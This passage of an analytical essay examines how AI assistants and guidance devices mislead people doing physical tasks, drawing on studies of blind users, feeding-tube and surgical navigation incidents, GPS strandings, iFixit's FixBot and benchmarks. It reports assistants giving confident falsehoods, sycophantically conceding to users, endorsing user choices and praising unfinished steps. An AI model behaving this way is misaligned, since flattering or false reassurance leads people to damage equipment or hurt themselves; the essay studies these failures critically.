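The blind people in *Lost in Instructions* had good reason to pay close attention to what they felt with their hands, but the AI assistants gave them little help in interpreting it. The researchers interviewed 15 blind people about assembling, using and repairing household products. They then watched seven others assemble a desk organiser and a ring light, and set and repair a lamp timer and an alarm clock. Participants used assistants such as Be My AI and ChatGPT to interpret the manuals, and had four times as much time as sighted people had needed.

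Only one of the seven people's 42 attempts succeeded without the experimenter's help, counting setting and repairing as separate tasks. The scoring was strict, because one mistake made every later step count as wrong, but the advice was also very poor. The researchers judged that 64% of the assistants' responses contained confident falsehoods. About 80% relied on colours, labels or figures in the manual, even when participants had asked for something they could feel.

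Participants could have checked some of the false statements by touch. An assistant directed a participant to the back of the alarm clock for a switch that was on the top. Another response described an arrow on the timer as raised when it was flat. In principle, a user who feels a smooth surface where the assistant said there was a control has strong evidence that the assistant is wrong.

One interviewee ran her hands over a device in search of a button that did not exist, convinced that she was missing something. In that situation, she said, "you start doubting yourself instead of the instructions". She felt the surface accurately and did not take it as a sign that all was well, so this isn't misread feedback in the strict sense. But the effect was similar, because she took evidence that the advice was wrong as a sign of her own incompetence. Sighted novices may do the same when a part will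 not go where the assistant says it should.

An assistant also told participants to listen for a click from the alarm clock, but the click never came. A user who believes that a good connection always clicks would take the silence as a sign that she had failed, and she might take apart something that was already correct. The researchers report that false statements of this kind led to wasted effort and repeated searching.

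The closest case to misread feedback is an interviewee's account of building a utility cart. At first, he said, "it felt like the part fit". When other things began to feel wrong, he video-called a sighted volunteer, who said he had made a mistake, and he had to start again. Nothing in his account suggests that an assistant had told him how the fit would feel. He seems to have been misled by the part itself, much like the person with the reversed bookcase panel.

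A former carpenter made the only successful attempt, assembling the ring light. He also completed three of the four steps for the desk organiser, while two participants who rated themselves as experts with AI tools completed none. He did no better than anyone else on the timer and the clock. One person's results prove little, but his fit the idea that knowing how a good joint feels helps more than knowing how to question an assistant.

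When participants asked for help, the experimenter described how each part felt, how to hold it and how the finished step should feel. Participants made almost 80% fewer requests for clarification than with the AI tools. This doesn't show that the descriptions alone would have been enough, because the experimenter was a human in the same room and the figure counts questions, not mistakes.

The interviewees had asked for much the same thing. One suggested an instruction to turn a part clockwise with light finger force until it clicks once, and to back off and realign it if it doesn't click. This instruction combines an advance description with a **stop rule**, a stated observation that means the user should stop and check before applying more force or moving on. A sighted person tightening a pipe fitting could use such an instruction just as well.

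### Headsets and cameras

By contrast, guidance seemed to help in the study reported in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (Bellos, Li and colleagues, 2025). Twelve students made tea, a dessert quesadilla and rolled sandwiches, and applied a tourniquet. Each did every task three times, once with only a brief statement of the goal, once with paper instructions and once with an AI assistant in an augmented-reality headset. The order varied between participants. The assistant tracked the current step through a camera and started a conversation if the user seemed to have done something out of order or was taking too long.

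| Guidance on the first attempt | Tasks completed successfully | Steps with an error | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 20% | 39% | 106 seconds |
| Paper instructions | 29% | 18% | 144 seconds |
| AI assistant | 70% | 16% | 187 seconds |

People with the assistant made errors in nearly as many steps as people with paper instructions, but completed more than twice as many tasks. The assistant may have helped them avoid or repair the mistakes that would have ruined the result. If so, its questions may have mattered more than its instructions. The difference could also be due to chance, because the groups were small. The 29% is 28.57% before rounding, which is consistent with two successes in seven attempts.

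The benefit also seemed to last. People who used the assistant first succeeded in 67% of later attempts without any instructions, compared with 50% for those who started with paper. Practice would explain some of this, because everyone repeated the same tasks. But if people do learn from an assistant what a good result looks like, they should depend less on its descriptions next time. They could also learn a false description and apply it to every later job.

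These results are good evidence that a headset assistant can help with short, familiar tasks, but weak evidence about misread feedback, because Bellos and colleagues did not plant wrong advice or ask participants how they had interpreted what they felt. Most of the tasks also involved little force. The tourniquet task was an exception, and people did better with the assistant there too, but the researchers identified errors from video, which doesn't reliably show how tight a strap is.

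*ProcAgent* (Zahid, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent assistant that watches someone assemble flat-pack furniture and tracks which steps can follow which. When the camera's view doesn't fit the expected sequence, the assistant asks the user about what the camera can't show, such as whether the table legs are securely attached, before correcting her. Ten people who used it rated it well for clarity and usefulness.

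Asking the user whether a step succeeded is better than assuming it did, and Zahid and colleagues report that these confirmations were a key reason people kept to the right order. But the answer to the question about the legs depends on what the user takes "securely attached" to mean. If she has mistaken a crossed thread for a tight one, she will say yes, and the assistant will record her mistake as a completed step. Zahid and colleagues point out that lightweight vision models cannot reliably tell a partly aligned leg from a fully secured one, so the assistant may not detect the error from the camera. Asking her to wiggle the leg and report whether it moves would give the assistant better evidence.

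The system also follows the principle that a needless interruption is often worse than a missed one when people can stop using the assistant. This is sensible when the user is building a shelf she can easily take apart, but harder to defend just before she tightens a bolt into soft wood, because the interruption takes seconds and the damage is permanent.

### What a direct test would look like

A direct test would need wrong advice, a physical signal that an instrument can measure, and instructions that differ only in what they tell the user to expect. Researchers have used most of these elements separately. Robots have recorded the torque on a screw as its thread failed, and Ho and colleagues planted errors in guidance. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), participants received ambiguous assembly instructions so that they would need help from a remote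 assistant who could not see their work. Video benchmarks can't replace a direct test because they check whether an assistant notices a mistake and involve no user whose expectations could change.

The pipe fitting would make a good task. People with no plumbing experience could screw plastic fittings into a rig that records torque and the angle of each turn. Most of the joints would be sound, but one late in the series would have a damaged first thread, so that it binds at once however carefully the participant starts it. Without the damage, only the clumsier participants would encounter binding.

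Everyone would get the same instructions except for one sentence. The assistant would tell one group that the fitting will feel stiff. It would tell a second group that the fitting should turn freely by hand for the first two turns and then tighten. A third group would hear a remark of similar length unrelated to how the joint feels. The assistant could also ask a fourth group to pause and describe the joint before continuing, but that would test a remedy rather than the cause.

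The rig would measure how far each person turned the faulty fitting before stopping. It should also record how often people stop at joints with no fault, because an instruction that made them stop at every joint would otherwise appear very effective.

The experimenters couldn't tell from stopping times alone why someone had carried on. They could borrow a method from Manzey and colleagues' second experiment and halt some participants after the first stiff turn. They would then ask them what they had felt, whether they thought the joint was sound and what they intended to do next.

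| What she felt | What she thinks of the joint | What she intends to do | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Sound | Keep turning | She missed the signal |
| Stiffness | Sound | Keep turning | She misread the signal |
| Stiffness | Probably faulty | Keep turning | Impatience, or deference to the assistant |
| Stiffness | Probably faulty | Stop and check | She read the signal correctly |

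If misleading descriptions work as the Bayesian example suggests, the first group should have more people in the second row than the other groups do, but no more in the first row. Questioning people might make them suspicious, so the experimenters should leave the other participants uninterrupted and use only their stopping times. They could also have a separate set of people hear the instruction and then estimate how likely a sound joint is to feel stiff at the start. Those estimates would replace the assumed figure of 0.8.

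The test would need many more people than most of the studies described here. Each participant can provide only one clean result, because anyone who has just stripped a thread will be wary of the next fitting. Suppose 60% of people stop in time after the neutral remark and 40% after hearing that the joint will feel stiff. An experiment would then need about 97 uninterrupted people in each of those two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study with 12 participants would very probably miss it.

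The strength of the fault should vary too. Ho and colleagues' participants had little trouble with a cap that would not come off, and perhaps people would never ignore a fitting that hardly turns, whatever description they were given. A misleading sentence should have the most effect when the resistance is moderate and a novice could take it for either a good joint or a bad one. If the sentence made no difference even then, that would be strong evidence against the theory that advance descriptions change what a signal means.

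## Reports from devices and apps in use

Controlled studies have involved a few hundred people at most, but AI guidance for hands-on work is already common. Aviva's *AI meets DIY* (February 2026) reports a survey of 2,002 UK adults that the polling company Censuswide conducted in late 2025. Half of them had used AI for help with home repairs or installations. Of these users, 70% said they had completed the job and 7% said they had not. Aviva does not account for the other 23%. If the sample is representative, the 7% alone represents nearly two million people.

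Many of the jobs the users had done depend on feel. About 58% had done some plumbing work, 12% had changed a tap, and 8% had repaired or replaced a fuse box or circuit breaker.

Aviva, an insurer, commissioned the survey. The published results don't cover what people felt or saw while they worked, so they can't show how often anyone misread a signal. The success rate is also based on people's own judgement of the finished job. Aviva also reports that 13% spent between £250 and £499 fixing failed attempts, almost twice the share who said they had failed. Some jobs may have failed after people had declared them finished, but Aviva does not say whether the two percentages refer to the same group of people.

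### Feeding tubes that went into the lungs

Problems with medical devices are better documented than problems with home repairs, because hospitals and manufacturers report injuries to regulators. One of these devices guides nurses as they pass a thin feeding tube through a patient's nose and down the gullet to the stomach or small bowel. The tube sometimes goes down the windpipe into a lung instead. It can then puncture the lung and collapse it (a pneumothorax), or deliver liquid food into it.

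Many nurses insert feeding tubes blind and check the position afterwards with an X-ray. The Cortrak 2 system shows the path of the tube's tip on a screen as the nurse pushes, using an electromagnetic sensor on a wire inside the tube and a receiver on the patient's chest. Cortrak is a tracking device, not an AI assistant, but it also gives nurses information beyond what their hands feel.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to health-care providers about such systems in January 2018. The FDA's *CORRECTION* (2018) to that letter counted 51 reports of pneumothorax with Cortrak between January 2012 and July 2017. Eleven of them included a death, though the agency could not say in every case that the lung injury had caused it. *URGENT* (2022), a safety notice from the manufacturer, Avanos Medical, reported 60 injuries and 23 deaths linked to misplaced tubes since 2015. The recall that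 followed covered 629 devices in the United States, and the FDA put it in the most serious class in *Avanos Medical Recalls Cortrak 2 Enteral Access System*. Hospitals could keep the devices, but Avanos changed the labelling to tell users to confirm the tube's position by their hospital's own procedure before feeding.

In many of these cases the warning seems to have been on the screen. *Cortrak-Assisted Feeding Tube Insertion* (Bourgault, Aguirre and Ibrahim, 2017) reviewed 54 harmful events reported to the FDA over ten years. In 98% of them the tube had gone into the lungs, and clinicians had failed to recognise this in 89% of the tracings the researchers examined. *Intrapulmonary Feeding Tube Placements While Using an Electromagnetic Placement Device* (Metheny, Taylor and Meert, 2023) found 62 more lung placements in reports from 2019 to 2021, ten of them fatal. The reports cited user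 error in six cases, and the researchers thought it was implicit in most of the others. In 11 cases, staff had delivered food into the lung.

The users may not deserve all the blame, because the rule for reading the trace was poor. The manufacturer's guidance treated a trace that strayed far from the body's midline as a sign that the tube was in a lung. Taylor, Manara and colleagues (2020), in *Cortrak feeding tube placement*, found that 33% of traces from correctly placed tubes strayed more than 5 centimetres from the midline. Even if every tube in a lung produced such a trace, the trace would be only about three times as likely with a tube in a lung as with a correctly placed one. About one tube in 80 enters a lung, so a nurse who withdrew the tube at every such deviation would withdraw roughly 26 correctly placed tubes for each one in a lung. That may still be worth doing, since reinserting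 a tube is a small burden compared with a collapsed lung. But a nurse who has seen dozens of harmless deviations learns to discount them.

The guidance could also give false reassurance. Under it, a trace entering the lower left part of the screen meant that the tube had reached the stomach, but in 26.5% of cases the tube was still in the gullet at that point. Taylor and colleagues recommend looking instead for the bends that a tube makes as it follows the stomach and the first part of the bowel. At least 99.4% of correctly placed tubes showed the first of these bends when they reached it, and no tube in a lung showed any. The bends are therefore a much better check than the distance from the midline, though a nurse has to push the tube further before using them.

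The published reviews contain much less about touch. Both the FDA and Avanos tell users to withdraw the tube if they meet any resistance. This implies that resistance may indicate a misplaced tube, but the rule doesn't help if a tube slides easily into a lung. *Training Suggested When Changing Brands of Enteral Feeding Tubes* (Wallace, 2014), an advisory from Pennsylvania, suggests that this can happen. Hospitals there had switched to a new brand of tube, which nurses inserted blind, and lung placements rose from six in the whole of 2012 to 25 in the first ten months of 2013. The staff involved had years of experience. Staff at one hospital described the new tubes as "slicker" and thought they might meet less resistance on the way down. If so, resistance was no longer as informative as it had been with the old tubes, and the nurses couldn't have known this until the X-rays came back.

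### Why 89% and 3% can both be right

The case against Cortrak looks much weaker in research that also counts successful insertions. *Pneumothoraces Prevented With Use of Electromagnetic Device to Place Feeding Tubes* (Bourgault, Powers and Aguirre, 2020) combined 32 studies with 17,039 insertions. Tubes entered the lungs 209 times, and the operators failed to recognise this on the screen in seven of those cases (about 3%). Only three patients had a pneumothorax. When nurses place tubes blind, between 19% and 28% of the tubes that enter a lung cause one, so the same 209 lung placements might have caused 40 or more.

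The two reviews have sharply different findings because they drew on different cases. A nurse who sees the trace veer off and pulls the tube back has nothing to report to the FDA, so the reports consist almost entirely of cases in which nobody noticed. The 89% describes how injuries happen, but it doesn't measure how often nurses misread the screen.

The 3% may be too low for ordinary hospitals. Researchers who publish studies of a device tend to work with trained and motivated teams, and Taylor and colleagues write of near-zero misplacement only "in expert centres". But in a more recent study, *Learning curve of nurse‐performed electromagnetic‐guided nasogastric tube placement in adult ICU patients*, nurses who were still getting used to such a device had one tube enter the windpipe and caused no pneumothorax. They repositioned the tube in nearly half of the procedures, often because they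 had seen it taking a poor path. A display can therefore help people catch errors as well as cause them to miss some, and Cortrak probably prevents more injuries than it causes when trained staff use it.

### Sinus surgery by a screen

Cortrak's display usually showed correctly where the tip had been, but people misinterpreted it. The allegations against the TruDi Navigation System are that the display itself was wrong. TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its maker, Acclarent, added machine-learning software that identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points the surgeon chooses.

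A February 2026 Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, compared reports to the FDA about a surgical device from before and after AI was added to it. In about three years without AI, the agency had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about the position of an instrument. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

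All of these reports are unconfirmed. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, sometimes describe the same incident twice and cannot establish blame on their own. Reuters does not say how many operations used TruDi in each period, so the rise could partly reflect wider use. It could also partly reflect a greater readiness to report problems with a product that people knew contained AI. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and the system or its AI. The two stroke patients have sued, and Acclarent denies their allegations.

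There is firmer evidence that the display could be wrong, but not that AI was the cause. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that one version of the software displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The FDA attributed this to a change in software design. The record does not mention AI or any actual injury, and the two lawsuits concern operations in which the surgeon used a balloon to widen the sinus opening. Some error is normal for this kind of equipment. In UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024), the surgeon Martin Citardi says that error should ideally be less than 1 millimetre but is more than 1.5 in practice, and that some surgeons report more than 3.

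If the screen shows the wrong position, a surgeon could misinterpret what they feel. Firm resistance would be expected with the tip against one piece of bone but alarming against another. None of the accounts in Reuters' investigation describes what a surgeon felt. The closest is a court filing in which a patient's lawyer said the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Reuters could not see the records. If the lawyer is right, the surgeon was mistaken about where he was, but it is not known whether he felt any sign of it in the tissue.

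### Roads that get worse

Drivers were in a similar position long before people used AI assistants, because satellite navigation gives them one instruction at a time and cannot sense the road surface. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, collected 158 news reports of serious incidents in which navigation devices played a part and 52 people died in total. In 31 of the incidents, a vehicle got stuck or stranded, and this happened more often than expected on dirt roads and in bad weather.

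A deteriorating dirt road is a gradual signal, and some drivers noticed it and kept going. A British couple and their children were stranded for four days in Australia on an unsealed road that heavy rain had turned to mud. They had followed the device because they thought its route was a big shortcut. Shortcuts often use minor roads, so this belief would make a rough surface seem normal, though Lin and colleagues don't say whether the family reasoned that way. Another driver, who ended up in a swamp, said she had followed the device's route. She didn't know the area, she said, "so I just thought it was okay".

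Her remark is unusually direct evidence of the mechanism. She had no idea what the right road should look like, so she relied on the instruction to judge whether the one in front of her was acceptable. The device had only told her to continue, without describing the road. That was enough, perhaps because she assumed it would not send her down a road she couldn't use.

That assumption was often false. Missing or incorrect information about the roads contributed to 64 incidents, or 53% of those for which the researchers could identify a technological cause. In 30 of these, the problem was the physical character of the road, such as its width or surface. A device without such information can't rule out a muddy track when it plans a route for a family car.

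A display can also hide an error that the driver might otherwise notice. Navigation software corrects for small inaccuracies by moving the vehicle's position on the map to the nearest road. Lin and colleagues think this probably played a part when three people drove along railway tracks that ran beside a road, since the screen would have shown them on the road. One driver turned onto the rails at night and continued for ten kilometres. He jumped out before a train destroyed the car. The track must have felt very different from a road, but the report does not describe how he interpreted this. A display also hid an error from the officers of the Royal Majesty, whose chart agreed with their faulty GPS.

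Of the incidents where the researchers could tell whether the driver was local, 78% involved drivers from outside the area. This fits the idea that novices are the most exposed, but the figure overstates the effect of not knowing the roads because people use navigation more in unfamiliar places. Factors other than misreading also contributed, including distraction in 21 of the fatal incidents.

### A lid that would not close

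Reports about AI assistants for home repair are fewer and less serious. The most detailed one concerns FixBot, a voice and text assistant that the repair company iFixit launched in December 2025. FixBot is built on iFixit's library of repair guides and manuals, and the company promised it would adapt if a user said "wait, this doesn't match the picture". Hollister tried it for The Verge that month on a Nintendo 64 games console, an old Sony television monitor and a heat pump, and described the results in *I couldn’t fix it with iFixit’s AI FixBot*.

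Hollister had fitted a new cartridge slot to the console, and the lid would not close properly afterward. FixBot suggested that the new slot was not fully seated, but it was. FixBot then suggested that the console's feet were trapped inside, and his 15 minutes of free voice time ran out. He continued by text, and FixBot suggested that the buttons or their springs had slipped out of place, but they had not. Hollister found the cause himself. The plastic power button has a guide that must line up with the switch on the circuit board as the lid comes down. FixBot suggested the same cause one exchange later. Google's Gemini had given him the answer the first time he asked.

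Hollister correctly took the gap in the lid as a sign that something was wrong, and in the exchange he describes, FixBot never told him otherwise. Its wrong explanations did little harm because he could check each one by looking inside. An assistant that called the gap normal or told him to push the lid firmly would have been more dangerous, because the button and the switch were in the way. The case is reassuring in that respect, but Hollister is an experienced technology journalist who was looking for faults in the product. His free time with FixBot also ran out, which is a hazard however good the advice is, because users are most likely to exceed a time limit when a job is going badly.

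When Hollister asked how tight the screws should be, iFixit's FixBot told him to tighten them until they were snug and he could feel resistance, but not to overtighten them, because the plastic threads could strip. Hollister liked this advice, and it is sound for a screw that has started straight. Nothing went wrong with his screws, and the answer was more careful than "it will feel stiff", but it described only how a screw should feel at the end of tightening. Adding how freely the screw should turn at first would have given him a way to check that it had started straight.

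FixBot had a clearer chance to learn from physical feedback with the television, which switched on only when Hollister nudged the power cord. The cord turned out to be broken. FixBot advised him to remove the main circuit board and remelt its solder joints, although that board did not contain the power circuitry. When he sent a photograph, FixBot reported signs of a cracked or weakened joint, but an expert on these televisions told him the joints were fine. FixBot kept recommending the solder work even after he agreed to replace the cord.

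Nudging the cord can also disturb a cracked joint where the cord enters the set, so the symptom alone did not rule out FixBot's theory. Testing the cord would have ruled it out, and would have been far quicker and safer than opening a television that can hold a lethal charge. In this case the assistant, rather than the user, explained the evidence away, and it did not ask him to check the cord until he raised it.

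iFixit's chief executive, Kyle Wiens, responded quickly. He said that the voice mode should have carried an "alpha" label, meaning an early test version, and the company added one on 10 December along with a spoken warning that the feature was experimental. He also promised longer free sessions, and said that within a few months the voice mode would display iFixit's full guides. Wiens explained that FixBot had probably been working from a service manual for trained technicians, who would already have ruled out something as simple as a broken cord. He accepted that iFixit had "a responsibility to do better" with dangerous equipment.

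The full guides could make a real difference, because iFixit's written guide tells the user to remove the console's front feet before turning it over. FixBot had left this step out, and the feet fell out with a clatter. The warning label is less promising because it resembles the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment, which appeared with every instruction and had no measurable effect. By May 2026, iFixit's *Meet FixBot, Your AI Repair Helper* was advertising visual schematics and professional guides. In the sample conversation on that page, a user says that an iPhone runs slowly and sometimes shuts off, and FixBot searches for the problem and answers, "You need a new battery." This diagnosis is likely, but the user could quickly check it against the phone's own battery-health reading before buying a part.

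### Damaged drives and a dead car

For *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters*, an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) asked German computer repair shops whether customers had come to them after following bad advice from a chatbot. Shops in Bonn and Schweinfurt had seen no such cases, but Alexey Lavrov in Munich had seen several. Chatbots had encouraged people to rescue a damaged hard drive by running tests and repeatedly restarting the drive, both of which can make the damage worse.

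If a drive fails again after each restart, that is a sign that its owner should stop restarting it. But if a chatbot has presented restarting as a fix that may take several attempts, each failure looks like a reason to try again. Lavrov's account fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because he describes what the chatbots advised, not what his customers thought the failures meant. They may simply have been desperate to get their files back.

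Around the turn of 2026, a woman's Chevrolet Tahoe would not start the day after her husband replaced a sun visor, though the dashboard lights came on. According to The Autopian's *Here's Why You Shouldn't Blindly Trust AI For Car Repair*, an AI assistant told the couple that disturbing the wiring could stop the car's electronic control modules from working. The husband disconnected the battery for a while to reset the modules, and after that the car did nothing at all.

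The Autopian's writer thought a flat battery was much more likely. It would explain both the flashing lights on the first attempt and the silence on the second, and a cheap voltmeter would have settled the question in a minute. When the writer put the problem to ChatGPT, its answer listed a drained battery as possible but unlikely. A reader who typed in the same question got an answer with the battery at the top. Nobody has established the real cause. The couple didn't claim to understand what was happening, and the woman said in her video that she didn't know whether they were using ChatGPT correctly. They may have been misled about which signs mattered, but there is no evidence that they mistook the dead dashboard for progress.

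### What the reports leave out

None of these collections includes a usable total of attempts, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Wiens told The Verge that FixBot had assisted with 15,000 successful repairs during testing, but that figure leaves out failed repairs. The FDA's files and Lin and colleagues' news reports cover only failures. Lavrov sees only people whose drives have already failed, and answers from just three repair shops ranged from never to several times.

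The missing cases bias the evidence in different directions. Journalists prefer to report fatal accidents, so Lin and colleagues' collection probably exaggerates how often following a device ends in death. But if a driver dies alone, nobody may ever learn that she was following a device, and the collection will then miss her death. Among home repairs, a car that dies after someone fits a new sun visor makes a better video than a slow leak behind a cabinet.

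The lack of information about what people felt is a more serious problem for this subject, because the information is not missing at random. Someone who feels a fitting bind and takes it for normal tightening has nothing unusual to remember. If the joint later fails, she will probably say that everything went well until it leaked. Users who were suspicious but carried on can at least describe their doubts. Reports written afterward are therefore likely to miss the cases in which the misreading was most complete, so the scarcity of clear examples is only weak evidence that such cases are rare.

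Better records could recover some of the missing information. When Avanos issued its notice, it also withdrew a setting that let staff use Cortrak anonymously, so that hospitals would have a proper record of each placement. Researchers can compare the recorded trace with the X-ray and see what the nurse was shown. Lavrov similarly asks customers for their chatbot conversations before he starts work. He could also ask when they first noticed something odd and what they thought it meant, preferably before he tells them what was wrong with the drive.

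## Tests of the assistants themselves

Reports of actual use, such as Hollister's account of his repairs with FixBot, cover one conversation at a time. A benchmark gives many models the same questions or videos and scores every response, so it can measure how often an assistant makes mistakes, but usually no one is carrying out a physical task during the test.

*Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 991 questions that people had posted on Reddit about broken phones, computers and storage drives. Experienced technicians wrote the reference answers, and a language model graded the responses. All six models made substantial errors in diagnosing circuit boards, deciding what to repair first and recovering data safely. They often recommended risky recovery steps before telling the owner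 to secure the data, which is consistent with the bad advice Lavrov's customers in Munich had received from chatbots.

Each question was a self-contained message, so no model had to respond to a user who had followed its advice and then noticed something odd. Studies of longer conversations test that kind of exchange, but with trivia, logic puzzles and software tasks. They suggest how a user's report that a fitting is "stiff but moving" could lead a model to reply that this is normal.

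### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when an independent judgement would serve them better. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured it in GPT-5.4-mini by having a scripted user repeatedly argue for an answer other than the model's. Under this pressure, the model's accuracy was 59.6% with no special instructions, 81.9% with an instruction to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and 8.7% with an instruction to put agreement first.

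A paragraph of instructions can therefore reduce sycophancy a good deal, but a company might lose approval by adding it. Naveed and Fain also had 398 people use the different versions to discuss policy questions or improve an email. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the version without special instructions. The finished emails were of similar quality across versions. None of these tasks risked physical damage. People might think less of an agreeable assistant if a joint they repaired with its help leaked, but they will usually rate the chat before a leak has had time to appear.

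Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* that how readily a model gives in to a user depends mostly on how hard the user's claim is to check. They asked eight models 200 questions and then pushed a particular answer three times. On established facts, the models ended up adopting the user's wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations. On logic puzzles, they adopted it in 6.4% of conversations when a single clue was enough to refute it, and in 29.7% when refuting it required combining at least four clues. Appeals to authority or emotion worked no better than plain repetition.

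Most of these concessions came on puzzles that the models could not reliably solve. When two of the models ran again with maximum reasoning, they made no concessions on the puzzles. More reasoning helped because a puzzle contains all the clues. It might lead an assistant to ask a better question about a pipe fitting, but it can't reveal the angle at which the threads met.

Results varied widely on the questions that had no checkable answer. The models endorsed invented figures for unmeasured quantities in 8.0% of conversations and the user's personal choices in 77.0%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which discourages models from inventing figures but includes no comparable rule against approving of a choice. A message such as "it's stiff but moving, so I'll keep going" implies that the thread is sound, which the assistant can't check, and also invites approval of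 a decision. It is unclear which of the two figures better predicts how often models would endorse such a message.

Sycophancy does not always lead to reassurance, since it would also favour agreeing with a user who wrote that she thought the thread was crossed. But a novice may have got the idea that stiffness is normal from the assistant's description of what to expect. When she repeats it and the assistant agrees, she may feel that she has two opinions in favour of carrying on, although both come from that description.

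### Building on an early mistake

An assistant can also mislead a user who expresses no opinion, because it responds to its own earlier messages as well as the user's. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems. The models averaged about 90% when they received the whole task at once, and about 65% when a simulated user revealed it piece by piece. They tended to fill the gaps with assumptions, offer a complete solution too early and then rely on it too heavily. These models are now old, but users still reveal the details of a repair piece by piece. The user mentions the stiffness only after she has felt it, and may never mention that the fitting leans.

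*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that performance on the arithmetic problems partly recovered when researchers deleted the model's earlier replies from the conversation. In some conversations, the model invented a detail in one reply and carried it through several more, which led to a wrong answer. An assistant's statement that "it will feel stiff" could persist in the same way. When the user later reports stiffness, this matches the earlier statement, so the assistant has no obvious reason to reconsider.

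Asking a model to answer again is unlikely to correct a mistake. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, collected 81 factual questions that a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, still answered wrongly after one request to answer again. Further requests corrected two of the answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of them, depending on the wording. Merely telling a model it was wrong tended to unsettle correct answers without correcting wrong ones.

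Starting a new chat may help more with a repair than it did in Tran's test. The errors in that test probably came from the model's training, so they recurred in every chat, whereas an assumption about a pipe fitting may exist only in the current conversation. But a user who opens the new chat with "it's supposed to be stiff, right?" reintroduces the assumption.

Models can often correct an error once someone tells them where it is, according to research cited in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026). A plumber could tell the assistant that the fitting had bound in the first turn and that the assistant's description was wrong for that stage, but the novice can't, because she learned what to expect from that description.

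### Answering without asking

Knowing when the stiffness began and whether the fitting sits straight would help a lot in telling a crossed thread from a sound one. An assistant that has neither fact should ask. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models' ability to do this with 5,251 problems from which they had removed one or more necessary facts. The models could request the missing facts one at a time before answering.

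The models usually recognised that something was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems that lacked two facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. They also often stopped asking questions before they had enough information to determine the answer. Models that asked a poor first question but kept going gathered enough information almost as often as models that had started well. In medical problems based on diagnostic decision trees, asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually obtained every fact.

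A model can do well on a test without asking for missing information, so its failure to ask is easy to overlook. Huang and colleagues note that on an earlier medical test, one model got 60% to 70% of cases right from the incomplete description alone. The same could happen with pipe fittings. Sound joints also stiffen towards the end, so if users report stiffness whenever it occurs and one joint in ten is cross-threaded, about nine in ten reports will come from sound joints. An assistant that always replies "that's normal" will be right about 90% of the time, even though its reply doesn't help the user tell a cross-threaded joint from a sound one.

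Assistants differ in how much they ask. In *LHAW* (2026), a test of AI agents on long digital tasks, GPT-5.2 asked for needless clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs. Repair assistants may also struggle to ask the right amount, and a user who has to answer five questions before each step will probably stop using the assistant.

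Software might help decide when a question is needed. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained simple detectors on the internal activity of six open models to recognise when a conversation still lacked enough information. With a detector controlling when to answer, the models did nearly as well as they would have if someone had told them which questions were still unanswerable. In conversations, though, the detectors were no better than a program that checked only which words appeared, and such a program would not flag "it's stiff but moving" as unusual.

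None of these studies gave a model a report of a stiff joint, so it is an inference that their results extend to false reassurance. Researchers could test this with little effort by writing pairs of conversations that open with the same words, one about a sound joint and one about a crossed thread. The simulated user would say when the stiffness began only if the assistant asked. They would then compare how often the assistant said "that's normal" in each case, and the rates would be the same for an assistant that never asked.

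### Watching for mistakes on video

An assistant with a camera can speak up before the user reports a problem, but it must decide when to do so. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) presents a benchmark that tests this decision with 2,458 videos of people cooking, exercising, and handling or assembling objects. At each test point, the model receives the conversation so far and up to a minute of the most recent video. It must then stay silent, give the next instruction, confirm that a step is complete, or point out a mistake.

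Most such benchmarks use a score called F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the assistant's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real mistakes that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a cook makes ten mistakes, and the assistant raises 20 alarms, four of which match a mistake. Precision is 0.20, recall is 0.40 and F1 is 0.27. An assistant can't get a high F1 by raising alarms constantly, which lowers precision, or by staying quiet, which lowers recall.

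Liu and colleagues scored the models from 0 to 100 using a version of F1 that gives partial credit for similar wording. Gemini 3 Pro scored 42.0 on instructions, 33.8 on pointing out errors and 34.3 on correcting them. Its response-quality scores dropped more, from 33.0 for instructions to 20.2 for errors. Doubao-Seed-1.8, from the Chinese company ByteDance, showed the same pattern.

In one video, a person makes a pizza in a mug. When the reference answer is a warning to measure salt with a clean, dry spoon, Gemini 3.1 Pro replies, "Perfect. Now add 1/16 teaspoon of baking soda." This is a case of assumed completion, with praise added. A language model wrote the reference dialogue from human annotations of the video, so a sensible coach might also have skipped the spoon warning. Even so, the assistant didn't have enough grounds to say "Perfect."

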